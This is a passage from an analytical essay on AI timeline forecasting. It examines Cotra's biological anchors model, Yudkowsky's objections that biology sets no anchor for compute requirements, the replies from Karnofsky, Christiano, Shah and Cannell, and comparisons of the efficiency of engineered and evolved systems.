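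In her spreadsheet, the probability that the requirement is higher than all six hypotheses suggest falls from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100, and the difference is redistributed among the six hypotheses. The medium-horizon hypothesis, for example, rises from 30% to about 32%. A reader who commented on one of Karnofsky's posts took the 10% to mean that even 1e70 FLOP would not be enough with the ideas of 2020. The reader thought this might be because no brute-force search would find the right architecture, or because nobody could supply the right data and training environments.

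An allowance of seven percentage points over 75 years is small, and it covers only discoveries that make feasible what was previously impossible. Neither this allowance nor the halving times would capture a discovery that suddenly cut a requirement from 1e34 FLOP to 1e28. Cotra has no parameter for such a discovery, but she does make an argument about how it would affect the forecast.

### "That route or any cheaper route"

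Cotra models one way to build transformative AI, which is to train a single very large model. She argues that the forecast can still be useful if developers build it another way. Once the large model is affordable, she writes, somebody could plausibly build transformative AI by "that route or any cheaper route". The alternative might be a collection of different technologies that together transform the economy, or a single program built by methods unrelated to modern machine learning. Developers would have a reason to choose either one only if it were cheaper or available sooner.

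The same reasoning applies to the compute requirement, which is the least training compute that would work. Any method that works sets an upper limit on the requirement, and a new method can lower the requirement but not raise it. If Cotra is right about how much compute it takes to train a large model, her distribution should be too high as an estimate of the requirement, and her probabilities of transformative AI by any given date should be too low.

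This argument assumes that the large model would work. Cotra bases this assumption on the theoretical feasibility of local search, meaning that a process that keeps making small improvements, as gradient descent and natural selection do, can eventually find a sufficiently capable system. The argument also assumes that her compute estimates are right. If the large model needs more compute than she estimates, her figure is not an upper limit.

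Cotra nevertheless treats her result as a rough central estimate. The model gives a probability of about 46% that the compute will be affordable by 2050, and she hardly adjusted this when she chose 2050 as her median date for transformative AI. She saw several sources of distortion in the model, many of which make its probabilities too high. She expected it to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, because datasets, safety testing or regulation might hold developers back even if they could pay for the compute. By about 2075, she expected it to underestimate the chance, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different method.

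Readers of Karnofsky's post disagreed about how serious a shortage of data would be. One argued that language models were a lucky case because plenty of text already existed to train them on, and that nobody knew what data could be used to train a transformative model. Another replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build training environments and collect examples.

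Cotra also interpreted her hypotheses broadly. Each stands for a range of difficulty, and she assumed that many unknown methods besides the one she described might work within that range. This makes it harder to treat the distribution as an upper limit. Lowering the estimate because somebody might find a method that needs less compute is legitimate if her probabilities cover only the large model, but it counts the same possibility twice if they already allow for such methods. Cotra admitted that she was "mentally running together" many different considerations that a more careful analysis would separate. Some of her technical advisers remained fairly confident that her probabilities were too low.

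### Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky

These passages became part of a dispute in December 2021, after Yudkowsky published a dialogue criticising the report. In it, a character representing Open Philanthropy says that the estimate depends on developers training AGI by gradient descent, and can hardly imagine another way. Karnofsky objected in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra had made no such assumption. He quoted at length her argument about routes that need less compute, along with her remark that researchers would probably find an entirely different method in the long run.

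Karnofsky thinks the calculation is most useful as a "soft upper bound", an idea he had defended earlier in his post on bounding rather than pinpointing AI timelines. New methods are one reason to expect the true requirement to be lower, so on this view the prospect of them is not an objection to the report. As he reads Cotra, she thought her median was probably too cautious for reasons like this, but she also adjusted in the other direction, partly because of a general burden of proof.

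This answers the objection that the report ignores other methods, but it does not show that the upper bound holds, which Yudkowsky also disputed. He thought a GPT-style model scaled up to Cotra's estimate of human size would probably stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, and he called the assumption that it could reach human intelligence "not only tentative but probably false". Karnofsky called a slightly modified version of the assumption "tentative and probably true". He did not claim that the exact GPT architecture would be enough, but he thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, particularly with decades to improve the methods and training environments.

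They also disagreed about how soon the methods would change. Yudkowsky wrote that if AGI arrived in 2040, it would be built by a method nobody yet knew how to use. Karnofsky considered dramatically new methods possible but saw no basis for Yudkowsky's confidence, since deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade. He conceded that if people expected AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, the report gave them no argument for changing their minds.

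## Yudkowsky's case that biology sets no anchor

Karnofsky was answering the charge that Cotra had overlooked new methods. Yudkowsky also had a more basic objection, which would apply even if she had allowed generously for them. He holds that biology does not show how much compute people need to build AGI at any stage of their knowledge. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues this with an imaginary Moravec in 1988, an anonymous person who adds up evolution's computation in 2006, and a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy in 2020, and he gives all three much the same answer.

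### Hardware, knowledge and the compute requirement

Yudkowsky treats the date of AGI as depending on three factors. The first is available computing power, which has grown steadily enough to plot on a graph. The second is knowledge of cognition and algorithms, which also grows, but nobody has a good way to measure it. He writes that "we know almost nothing" about the third, which is how much computing power is needed to create AGI at each level of knowledge.

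His argument comes down to an inequality. Let H(t) be the compute a project can afford in year t, K(t) what people know by then, and R(K) the compute requirement at that level of knowledge. AGI becomes feasible when

**H(t) ≥ R(K(t))**

The left side rises over time and the right side can only fall, so Yudkowsky expects the two to meet eventually. A forecaster has to know both sides to say when they will meet, or at what level of compute. He compares Moravec to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Moravec could estimate the retina's computation and extend the trend in chips, but he could not get R from either.

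Knowing how fast R falls would not be enough either. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ required to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum. A halving time for compute requirements also gives only a rate of decline, and Cotra used biology to estimate the starting level.

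Yudkowsky argues that biology offers only one data point, which comes from evolution. Estimating R for human engineers in 2020 from that point would require knowing how much of an advantage their knowledge gives them over evolution's blind search, and how steeply R falls as knowledge grows. He thinks nobody knows either.

The imaginary Moravec reasonably replies that evolution is stupid, so engineers with as much computing power as evolution put into a brain should not find it very hard to arrange it properly. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same theory, supercomputers should already match the vision and agility of spiders better than they do. Engineers might eventually need more or less hardware than a brain. A forecaster who puts the median at the brain's figure treats the two as equally likely, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to do so.

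Cotra defines the requirement by what a well-funded team could do with a given year's methods, as she restated in a comment under the dialogue. The requirement for 2020 is therefore a definite quantity that somebody could in principle estimate directly, without measuring knowledge, so the lack of a graph of human knowledge does not rule out her method. Yudkowsky's case depends on the further claim that biological quantities do not help in making the estimate.

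### The 20-watt argument

His best-known argument for that claim is about energy. The human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody thinks it was ever sensible to infer that AGI would need about 20 watts and would arrive when engineers could supply that much power to a computer. Electronic computers have drawn more than that since the 1940s.

Yudkowsky concludes that the argument from the brain's use of a resource "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. The argument is that a brain achieves intelligence with a certain amount of some resource, so a machine will need a similar amount. It sounds plausible for computation but absurd for energy, so it cannot be valid in general. Anyone who applies it to computation needs an additional reason to think that computation is a special case.

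Yudkowsky suspects that people accept the comparison between the brain's computation and an AGI's only because they know so little about either. They can see that the two use energy in very different ways, because they know that neurons spend energy from food on pumping ions across membranes and chips spend electricity on switching transistors. They can't see the differences in computation, because they don't know how a brain's computations produce thought or how the first AGI's will.

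Karnofsky answers this near the end of his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He says he would in fact be interested in a forecast based on power if the world met six conditions:

- People had a reasonable way to measure the power a system uses for computation, leaving out waste.
- AI systematically got better as they used more of it.
- Their power use was just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.
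- They were just starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which were probably important in evolution and which programmers had failed to reduce to explicit rules.
- They had seemed to reach insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses.
- No better measure with similar properties was available.

He thinks computation is such a better measure, because the main benefit of more power would be more computation.

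This does identify a real difference, since computation can make up for missing knowledge, while electricity can do so only by powering computation. Scott Alexander gives extreme examples in *Biological Anchors*. With enough compute, people who had no idea how to design a mind could rerun evolution until something intelligent came out, and people who knew nothing about strategy could play Go by searching every possible sequence of moves. Better methods then reduce the compute needed to do what was already possible.

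Alexander contrasts this with a parody of the biological method. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space, extrapolates the growth of ocean liners, and predicts spaceships for the year when a liner will be as big as the Moon. With some deliberate fudging, Alexander arrives at 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. The scientist wrongly assumes that size gets a ship into space. Compute is a better quantity to extrapolate, because it does contribute to what an AI can do.

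But most of Karnofsky's conditions are reasons to use computation as the measure, and they don't show that AGI needs as much of it as the brain uses. Watts are a poor guide because different hardware gets very different amounts of computation from the same energy. Different algorithms likewise get different amounts of intelligence from the same computation, and nobody knows how much they differ. Only the comparison with insects directly addresses how much intelligence a given amount of computation yields, and it is as rough as Cotra's own check against bees and mice.

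Mark Xu defended much of Cotra's approach in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, but conceded that its estimate of the FLOP needed with 2020 methods might be wrong in the same way as an estimate based on power consumption. One could estimate how many watts a transformative system would need with 1950 technology, then reduce the figure as technology improved. Xu expected that estimate to be wrong.

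The 20-watt argument therefore refutes only those who infer a machine's use of a resource directly from the brain's, without evidence about the conversion rate. Karnofsky thinks there is some reason to expect scientists to match the brain's use of computation, which is a matter of software, sooner than its use of power, which is a matter of hardware. He does not develop the point. Yudkowsky agrees that software much more efficient than the brain's is possible, but he regards this as a fact about what could eventually be built, not about what engineers will know how to do in a given year.

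### Two unknown quantities

Yudkowsky sums up the problem with the proverb "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". We do not know how brains use computation or how the first AGI will use it, and our ignorance of both is no reason to expect them to match.

One commenter on the dialogue thought this set too high a standard for the biological figures. If we can estimate the brain's computation but don't know how efficient our systems will be compared with it, the commenter argued, we can treat that efficiency as another uncertain quantity and put a probability distribution on it too. The engineers' requirement is then R = B × r, where B is the biological quantity and r is the ratio of R to B.

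This is always possible, but it helps only if we have evidence about r that doesn't come from a guess about R. If we have such evidence that r lies between 1 and 1,000, measuring B narrows R to a range of three orders of magnitude. Without it, we should be as uncertain about r as we initially were about R, so measuring B doesn't narrow R at all.

If neuroscientists discovered that the brain does a hundred times less computation than Cotra assumed, her formula would lower the training estimates that start from the brain's speed by a factor of about 4,000. But the people who train neural networks would still have the same chips and algorithms, and would get the same results from them. Cotra's estimate should change only if the discovery is evidence about how much computation intelligence takes in general, not just about how one animal's brain works.

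Biological compute estimates might well be some evidence about what AGI requires. Brains and AI systems have to solve many of the same problems, and a problem that inherently takes a lot of compute should take a lot for both. Engineers have also borrowed from biology. A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* described deep learning as partly an effort to reverse-engineer the brain, which would mean that technology's path is not independent of evolution's. Yudkowsky says only that we should not assume much correlation between the compute biology used and the compute AGI will need, so he can accept that there is a little.

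Another commenter there read Yudkowsky as describing two routes through a space of possible designs, and as placing the burden of proof on anyone who uses the length of evolution's route to predict the length of ours. Karnofsky was not persuaded, and wrote that a large difference between two processes does not refute the guess that one will need no more compute than the other. He is right, but that guess sets only an upper limit, which gives no reason to put the middle of a distribution at any particular point.

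Yudkowsky also thinks that someone who learned exactly how brains and AGIs use computation would see enormous differences and give up the comparison. If we can foresee changing our minds in that direction, he argues, we should change them now. That rule is sound, but his prediction may be wrong, because two machines can work on different principles and still use similar amounts of fuel. We can look at other technologies to see how large such differences in quantity tend to be. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah did this in a discussion that Yudkowsky started four years later, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). His main reply to the complaint that people and nature use different mechanisms was that such comparisons had "kinda sorta" worked in a few cases where the answer was known. He admitted that the argument was slightly crazy, but thought it was better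 than the other ways people had tried to forecast AI.

### Why a wide distribution does not help

Cotra's distribution is extremely wide, and Yudkowsky invents a character called Humbali to argue, roughly, that this much uncertainty already meets his objection. Humbali treats each biological estimate in turn as a base rate that anyone unsure of their own views should move towards. When an estimate fails, Humbali replaces it with a new one and recommends a wide margin of error on either side.

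Yudkowsky objects to using a biological estimate as the median of a forecast. A forecaster who centres a distribution on 3e34 FLOP claims that the requirement is as likely to be above that figure as below it, however wide the distribution is. In his extreme example, someone professes ignorance about when AGI will arrive and, because *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 50,000 years without building it, gives a median arrival date 50,000 years from now. That distribution is very wide, but it implies about a 99% chance that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years, which is a remarkably confident claim. Combining several biological estimates does not help if none of them bears on the answer.

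Yudkowsky thinks the history of such forecasts supports him, and he subtitled his dialogue "the trick that never works". Paul Christiano objected in the comments that it makes little sense to say a method has failed without saying what did better. As far as he could tell, forecasts resembling biological anchors had done relatively well compared with the alternatives. He also found Yudkowsky's reading of Moravec uncharitable. Christiano's objections weaken the appeal to history, though these forecasts could have done better than the alternatives and still tell us very little.

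### Errors in a predictable direction

The argument so far implies that a biological estimate could be wrong in either direction, but Yudkowsky also claims that he could have predicted the direction of some errors. When he saw the 2006 estimate of evolution's total computation, he dismissed it as absurdly high, even though he had not foreseen that gradient descent would take over the field. He reasoned that rerunning evolution would take an extreme amount of computation, and that the plan appealed to people mainly because it required no idea of how to design a mind. As researchers gained ideas, he thought, they would inevitably find a plan that needed less computation.

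He applies the same reasoning to Cotra's estimate. He writes that knowledge "is a ratchet that usually only turns one way", and that researchers have every incentive to look for the cheapest and quickest method. He mentions, without much faith in it, mixture-of-experts, a technique in which developers train a network in smaller pieces and combine them. If it matured, they might be able to train slices of a brain-sized network on fewer examples each, instead of training the whole network on a vast number. He cannot say which method will come next, but he is sure there will be one, particularly if AGI is still thirty years off.

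The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy raises a good objection. By this logic, someone in 1988 should have told Moravec that his figure was too high because engineers would improve on the brain, and that AGI would therefore arrive before 2010. In fact, building AGI with the methods known in 2010 would have taken far more computing power than Moravec estimated. Yudkowsky replies that Moravec's figure is too high as an estimate of the least computing power that could ever support a human-level mind and, separately, that it is useless for predicting when anyone will know how to build one with so little.

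Growing knowledge guarantees that R in 2040 will be no higher than R in 2020, but not that it will be lower than a number taken from biology. That number may have been below R all along, as Moravec's was. If deep learning brought AGI within reach of a large enough budget, it lowered R, although R can seem to have risen since 1988 because developers began to use far more compute for training. Yudkowsky recalls how little use they could have made of that compute before deep learning. The winning entry for a 2007 Netflix prize for predicting film ratings averaged the answers of 107 separate models, because there was no standard way to turn much more compute into a better single model until deep learning provided one.

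To claim that an estimate will predictably be too high, Yudkowsky therefore needs a starting figure at least as high as the true requirement at the time. Evolution's total compute is a plausible candidate, though even that depends on whether people could reproduce what evolution did. Cotra's estimate for 2020 is a candidate only if the large network she describes would work, which Yudkowsky doubts. He also has to show that the requirement will fall faster than she assumes, since her model already includes a steady decline. He tries to show this partly by testing her rate against the history of AI.

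His fictional opponent asks how he can be sure that Cotra's estimate is too high if the large network might not work with any amount of compute near it. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this and revises his position in the course of the dialogue. He now says that we would learn very little from the biological estimate on its own terms. Separately, he thinks that Cotra's dates are too late, based on his own picture of how AI develops.

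### From evolution's cost towards a single brain's

Yudkowsky proposes that people who still want to start from biology instead imagine the compute requirement for AGI sliding over time between two biological quantities. In 1960, he suggests, researchers knew so little that the quickest way to get AGI from an unlimited computer might have been to run a vast evolutionary tournament between programs, using 1e43 operations. By 2021 they had gradient descent, which he credits with reducing the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. Further discoveries should bring it closer to the computation used by one brain.

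It is plausible that the compute requirement falls over time, but Yudkowsky's picture gives almost no indication of how fast. A fall of ten orders of magnitude from 1e43 would bring it to 1e33. Yudkowsky describes the lower end as the compute needed to run one brain, which is a rate, so the natural total to use is Cotra's lifetime figure of 1e24, nine orders of magnitude further down. If the first ten orders took from 1960 to 2021, the requirement halved about every 22 months, and the other nine would take another 55 years at that pace. But the anonymous estimator in Yudkowsky's dialogue was still using evolution's total in 2006. If the fall began then, the requirement halved every five or six months, and the rest would take less than 14 years. Yudkowsky warns against this sort of extrapolation because researchers may already know of ways to reduce the requirement that outsiders have not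 heard about.

Yudkowsky also doesn't believe that the compute needed for AGI has to stop falling once it reaches the brain's level. His reference point is an imaginary textbook from the future that would explain how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. He calls the brain and evolution estimates "two bad anchors", and recommends using them together only because this at least makes people notice that the requirement is changing.

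Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been arguing for shorter timelines than Cotra's, commented that her framework already did this. That is partly true, since her hypotheses range from a human lifetime to evolution and all of them require less compute over time. But her model hardly changes their weights, and the evolution hypothesis keeps at least its original 10% even in 2100. In Yudkowsky's view, that hypothesis should lose probability as researchers learn to do without blind search.

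Kokotajlo also said he did not need Cotra's six hypotheses. He used her framework with his own distribution for the compute requirement, based partly on the biological figures. This may be a good way to forecast, but it is not much of a defence of the anchors. As another commenter, Adam Shimi, pointed out, someone who discards the anchors still has to find evidence of how much compute AGI needs, and Yudkowsky thought nobody had such evidence.

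### Nearly uninformative, or too high

Yudkowsky's revised position contains two conclusions that rest on different premises. One is that biological estimates are nearly uninformative. This requires that the compute needed for AGI depend heavily on what engineers know, and that the ratio between the compute biology uses and the compute engineers need be about as uncertain as the requirement itself. He does not need to predict any new method, or to say whether AGI will take more or less compute than Cotra thinks. The argument is weakest on the ratio, because if engineered systems turned out to lag behind evolved ones by a fairly regular factor, the brain would become informative again, even though it works nothing like a computer.

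To show that the estimates are too high, Yudkowsky needs some independent idea of the true requirement. His general pessimism about biology does not provide one, because an uninformative number may be too high or too low. Alexander makes a similar distinction in *Biological Anchors*. He was most persuaded by the arguments against using biology at all and against treating progress as gradual, which mostly add uncertainty. The claim that Cotra was wrong in a known direction seemed to him much harder to establish. Deep learning might never produce AGI, and the world might then wait decades for the right idea, or the method that worked might need more compute than deep learning. Such a warning would have been correct for every earlier forecaster, including Moravec, who expected AI too soon.

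Yudkowsky later put the weaker conclusion first in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where he summarised his long reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". His reason for adding that her timelines were too long was that people who offer an estimate can fairly ask a critic which way it is wrong. One participant disputed that he had only professed ignorance. Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017, not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and he had pushed back much harder against late dates than early ones.

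In the same discussion, another participant asked Shah how far a weak argument should move anyone, even if it is the best available. The participant's reasoning was that the clearest model of a subject can still be very unlikely to be right, and adding an unlikely model should hardly change the overall estimate. Shah agreed with this reasoning, but he gave the biological framework a medium chance of being a generally good way to think about the problem. This disagreement is about how likely biology is to be relevant rather than whether anyone can prove that it is, and it is much smaller than the one in Yudkowsky's dialogue.

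In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander judged that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky had predicted had yet occurred, but that Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting AGI before 2050 had been "basically on the mark". As Alexander reconstructs them, either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected, or researchers would find something better in the meantime. A third possibility was that deep learning would stall and nothing would replace it for decades. Alexander thinks the first has happened, although Yudkowsky's doubts about scaling up GPT made it the least likely of the three. This supports Yudkowsky's view that Cotra's dates were too late. It is much weaker evidence for his view that biology is irrelevant, because Alexander attributes Cotra's error mainly to how fast she assumed the compute requirement would fall, an assumption she had not taken from biology.

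## Whether engineered systems lag evolved ones by a predictable factor

Yudkowsky's argument would be much weaker if human designs fell short of natural ones by about the same factor in every field. The main evidence for such a factor is an eight-page document by Paul Christiano, which Cotra used in setting her numbers.

### Christiano's comparison

Christiano looked at problems that both evolution and engineers have tried to solve, such as pumping blood and turning sunlight into energy. For each, he estimated how much energy or mass the natural and artificial versions need for the same performance. Engineers usually did worse, but the gap was smaller and more consistent than he had first guessed. He put the gap at two to three orders of magnitude for running a device, with a further two to four for making it.

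| Engineered device | Natural counterpart | Measure | Engineers' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy to run | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy to run | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Efficiency of conversion | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Water plant | Time to repay the energy spent on making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Fuel made from electricity | Liver storing fat | Time to repay the energy spent on making it | 100 times worse |
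| V100 processor | Brain | FLOP per unit of energy | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 processor | Brain | Energy to make | 10,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor | Eye | Overall performance for the power used | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Machines that move | Animals | Energy to run | 100 times worse |

These figures come from quick calculations. A dialysis machine draws two or three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages out at 170 watts. Kidneys make up about 0.5% of the body's mass, so Christiano guesses that they use about that share of its 80 watts, or roughly half a watt. For manufacturing, he mostly converts a device's price to energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour. A solar panel then needs about 4,000 days to generate the energy equivalent of its price, while the fastest-growing water plants double their mass in half a day. This method counts spending on wages and research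 as energy, and Christiano thinks it could overstate evolution's advantage by up to a factor of ten.

Some entries do not match the calculations behind them. His calculation for energy storage gives 20,000 hours for the engineered system and 12 for the liver, a factor of more than a thousand, and his final guess for making a processor is 100,000 times worse rather than the 10,000 listed. The section on movement is mostly a list of things he would like to examine and has no calculation to support the factor of 100.

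A tenfold error hardly matters in a comparison this rough, but the choice of cases might. Christiano points out that a replacement organ a hundred times less efficient than the original would often be useless, so nobody tries to build it. He also left out most of the liver's functions because biologists don't understand them well enough to copy, and he worried that the same might be true of the hardest things biology does. The gap may therefore look regular partly because there are no devices to measure in the areas where engineers are furthest behind. AGI is more like the liver than the kidney in this respect, since nobody had built it in 2020.

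### What the gap does in Cotra's model

Cotra summarises Christiano's result a little more favourably to engineers, as a lag of one to three orders of magnitude in energy use and three to five in manufacturing cost. She compares the brain's FLOP/s to the energy an organ uses while it runs, and the computation of a whole childhood to the energy needed to build the organ. This is one reason she multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by only ten but the lifetime estimate by a thousand.

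Cotra drew on Christiano's document in choosing the factor of ten between the brain's speed and a model's. Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* that she also compared AI systems with animals that seem to have similar computing power. DeepMind's StarCraft system used about as much as a honeybee, and she found the two about equally impressive. Alexander says he has no idea what this means, since the two do such different things.

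Cotra also used the pattern to argue against low estimates. She thought the lifetime hypothesis would be most plausible if a transformative model could run on 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, at most a thousandth of the brain's rate. She considered this quite unlikely because our architectures would have to be much more efficient than those natural selection found, which did not fit what she knew of other technologies.

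Even a gap that engineers would call fairly consistent can leave training compute very uncertain, because training compute in Cotra's model grows almost as the square of the number of operations per second the trained network performs. Christiano's table ranges from ten times better to 10,000 times worse, and that full range would change the neural-network estimates by nine orders of magnitude, about half the distance between the lifetime and evolution totals.

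### Shah's tests

Rohin Shah defended the method in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* while admitting that it was slightly crazy. He was bothered by the claim that, at any given time, the gap between natural and artificial devices is about the same across fields. Anyone who thinks about how the devices work should find that surprising, and there is little written support for it.

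Shah could imagine believing the claim much more if somebody did the following:

- Specify which measures it applies to. It is obviously false of some, and Shah did not think he could repeat Christiano's exercise and be sure of choosing measures in the same spirit.
- Explain how it applies to AI. Cotra matches the size of a brain to the size of a network, but one could instead match the compute used to train each.
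- Make the estimates more precise and add more devices.
- Repeat the comparison for earlier dates, such as 1950 and 2000. If the gap is always similar across fields, progress on the chosen measures should be about equally fast in all of them.
- Develop a theory that predicts a constant gap, and then check that the theory supports using it for AI.

Christiano's notes on history allow a crude version of the test with earlier dates, and the result is discouraging. He estimates that processors became about a thousand times more energy-efficient between 2000 and the V100, or ten times every five years. If the V100 was 10 to 100 times worse than the brain, a processor from 2000 was 10,000 to 100,000 times worse. Since the 1960s, solar panels have become about a hundred times cheaper and perhaps ten times lighter for their output, and the best camera sensors seem to have barely improved between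 2003 and 2008. These fields improved at different rates, so processors may have been in the usual range only because of when Christiano made his comparison.

A defender could reply that some of these are the wrong measures, which is why Shah wants someone to specify the measures first. His sketch of a theory suggests choosing measures that both evolution and human engineers have been optimizing. Both are searches through enormous spaces of possible designs. He assumes that each is still far from the best design, and that one number, its "optimization power", describes how much of the space it has effectively covered. Performance in any sufficiently complicated field would then depend mainly on that number and very little on the field, so engineers at a given date would trail evolution by a similar amount on all such measures.

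This would explain why solar panels do well on one measure and badly on another only if evolution had selected much less strongly for conversion efficiency than for growth that uses few resources. That may be true, but it is easy to say after seeing the numbers. The theory also does not cover cases where evolution has almost reached the limit. Yudkowsky mentions ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel, which may be close to 100% efficient and would then leave engineers almost nothing to gain.

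Shah did not blame Open Philanthropy for leaving this work undone, because it would have taken a lot of time from people who had more useful things to do. These included a later study of how AI might speed up its own development, which he thought changed more minds. He also argued that a weak argument can reasonably change someone's view a lot if they started with almost no opinion. That supports using Christiano's factor provisionally, but it does not make the factor more precise.

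### Different routes through the space of designs

Shah's theory assumes that the amount of searching matters much more than the kind. Adam Shimi disagreed in the discussion of Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky, where he described evolution and research as two paths through a space of designs. He argued that researchers can use an insight to jump to a distant part of the space, which evolution cannot do, and that the two paths may not lead to the same region. If they don't, we can infer very little about the resources researchers will need from the resources evolution used.

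Shimi answered the objection that deep learning partly copies the brain by arguing that reverse-engineering a brain is a very human method that relies heavily on insight, and is nothing like what evolution did. He is right about the process, but the brain's FLOP/s describes a product, and a copy can resemble the original however it was made. His argument therefore weakens the evolution estimate, which counts the computation used in a search, more than it weakens the estimates based on the brain's speed. Those estimates depend on how much researchers copy the brain. If they copy its general way of computing, their first successful designs might need a broadly similar amount of computation, but there is no such reason to expect similar numbers if they find something quite different.

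Daniel Kokotajlo drew a different lesson from birds and planes. He argued that evolution tends to make things intricate, efficient and hard to understand, even when a simple, wasteful design would serve human purposes. Aeroplanes do not flap their wings, repair themselves or lay eggs, and their designers never had to understand how birds do these things. He therefore considered the brain's complexity very weak evidence that AGI will be hard to build. Aircraft engineers made up for crude designs with powerful engines, and AI developers might make up for theirs with compute. Kokotajlo saw the history of flight as a precedent for taking the lifetime estimate seriously.

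The precedent of flight supports the idea that a simple design can work if it has enough of the main resource. It gives less support to a predictable lag between engineered and evolved systems, because the gap depends on what people want from a flying machine. Planes easily beat birds on speed and payload, but the smallest drone Christiano found was 40 millimetres across, while the smallest flying insect is 0.15 millimetres. Someone forecasting flight in 1890 would have had to know which measure would matter.

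### How efficient the brain is

The evidence so far mostly suggests that engineered systems lag behind evolved ones. Yudkowsky thinks engineers with enough knowledge could do far better than the brain. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he is confident that they could build a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than a brain usefully performs.

Yudkowsky starts with the speed of neurons, most of which fire at most about 200 times a second. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything people do as quickly as they perceive must take no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A fast processor can simulate a thousand slow ones by doing their work in turn, but a thousand slow processors can't always simulate a fast one, because some steps depend on the results of others. Yudkowsky's example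 is a spreadsheet running on a computer that takes only 100 steps a second. It might need a billion processors looking up stored results, though the calculation doesn't inherently require that much computation.

He makes a similar argument about noise. Synapses are unreliable and transistors are precise, and precise parts can imitate an imprecise operation much more easily than imprecise parts can imitate a precise one. For example, neurons could add two 16-bit numbers exactly, but they would need more synapses than a chip needs transistors.

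Both arguments concern the number of operations a task takes, so they bear on the compute requirement. They are most convincing for tasks that need long chains of exact steps. They are less convincing for recognising a face, which tolerates some noise and can be done largely in parallel, and the V100 also gets most of its speed from doing many operations at once. Both arguments describe what a sufficiently skilled builder could do, so they leave open whether the builders of 2020 or 2030 would need more or fewer operations than the brain.

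Yudkowsky's other argument is about energy. Before a stretch of nerve fibre can fire again, it has to pump thousands of ions across its membrane. He concludes that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Neurons are much older than the brain's "software" for general intelligence, so evolution has had far longer to improve them. If evolution still left neurons this inefficient, he reasons, the software is unlikely to be near its own limit.

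Jacob Cannell, who had argued in a 2022 analysis that the brain is close to the physical limits for a computer of its kind, rejects the half-million figure. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he writes that Yudkowsky misunderstands Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit. A synapse multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection and adds the result to others, in analog form, and Cannell says this needs, at minimum, orders of magnitude more energy than erasing a bit.

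Comparing the brain's energy use with Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit cannot show how efficient the brain is unless we also know how much work each operation does. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7e21 bits a second. If the brain performs 1e15 operations a second, each one uses as much energy as erasing seven million bits. The brain looks extremely wasteful if an operation needs to erase only one bit, but much less so if a multiplication of useful precision inherently takes as much energy as thousands or millions of erasures.

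In a passage quoted by a critic in the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell says that the brain is a million times slower than digital computers, but also that this slowness is probably efficient for its energy budget because it allows full use of an enormous memory. Slow neurons therefore make sense for a brain that runs on 20 watts, but a machine with more power available still has the advantage Yudkowsky describes, because it can do more steps in a row.

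Cannell's critics mostly accepted his physics and asked why it should matter for AGI. The commenter who quoted him thought a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Others pointed out that electricity was a small part of the cost of computing. Cannell estimated that AGI in the near future would need about a kilowatt for each brain-sized agent, or roughly $2,000 a year for power and cooling. Kokotajlo replied that this was nothing for an AGI. Cannell agreed that the cost of energy probably would not limit the first such systems, but he expected energy to limit how many the world could run.

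He still thought AGI could not be 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a person, because it has to compete with human workers. At his electricity price, a machine drawing 10,000 times the brain's power would cost about $400,000 a year to run, which is a lot for most jobs. But a constraint that allows up to 10,000 times the brain's energy use does little to narrow a forecast.

### Efficient hardware and efficient algorithms

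Most of this dispute is about a quantity that does not appear in the compute requirement. The energy a system spends on a task is a product of two things:

**Energy per task = (energy per FLOP) × (FLOP per task)**

The amount of compute AGI needs depends on FLOP per task, which is a property of the algorithm. Energy per FLOP depends on the hardware, so a processor that used half the energy per operation would make a training run cheaper without changing the number of operations. Even if Cannell is right that the brain is near the physical limit of energy efficiency, a network might need a thousand times more operations than the brain or a thousand times fewer. His argument removes a premise from Yudkowsky's inference about software, but it doesn't show that human thinking is efficient, because evolution had much less time to improve human intelligence than to improve neurons.

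Confusing the number of operations a system needs with the energy it uses per operation can lead to bad forecasts. A commenter on *No human brains are not much more efficient than computers* said that if brains were much more efficient than computers, AGI would seem further away. That would follow if brains needed far fewer operations, because researchers would then have a lot to learn about algorithms, but not if brains only used less energy per operation, because developers can pay for more electricity.

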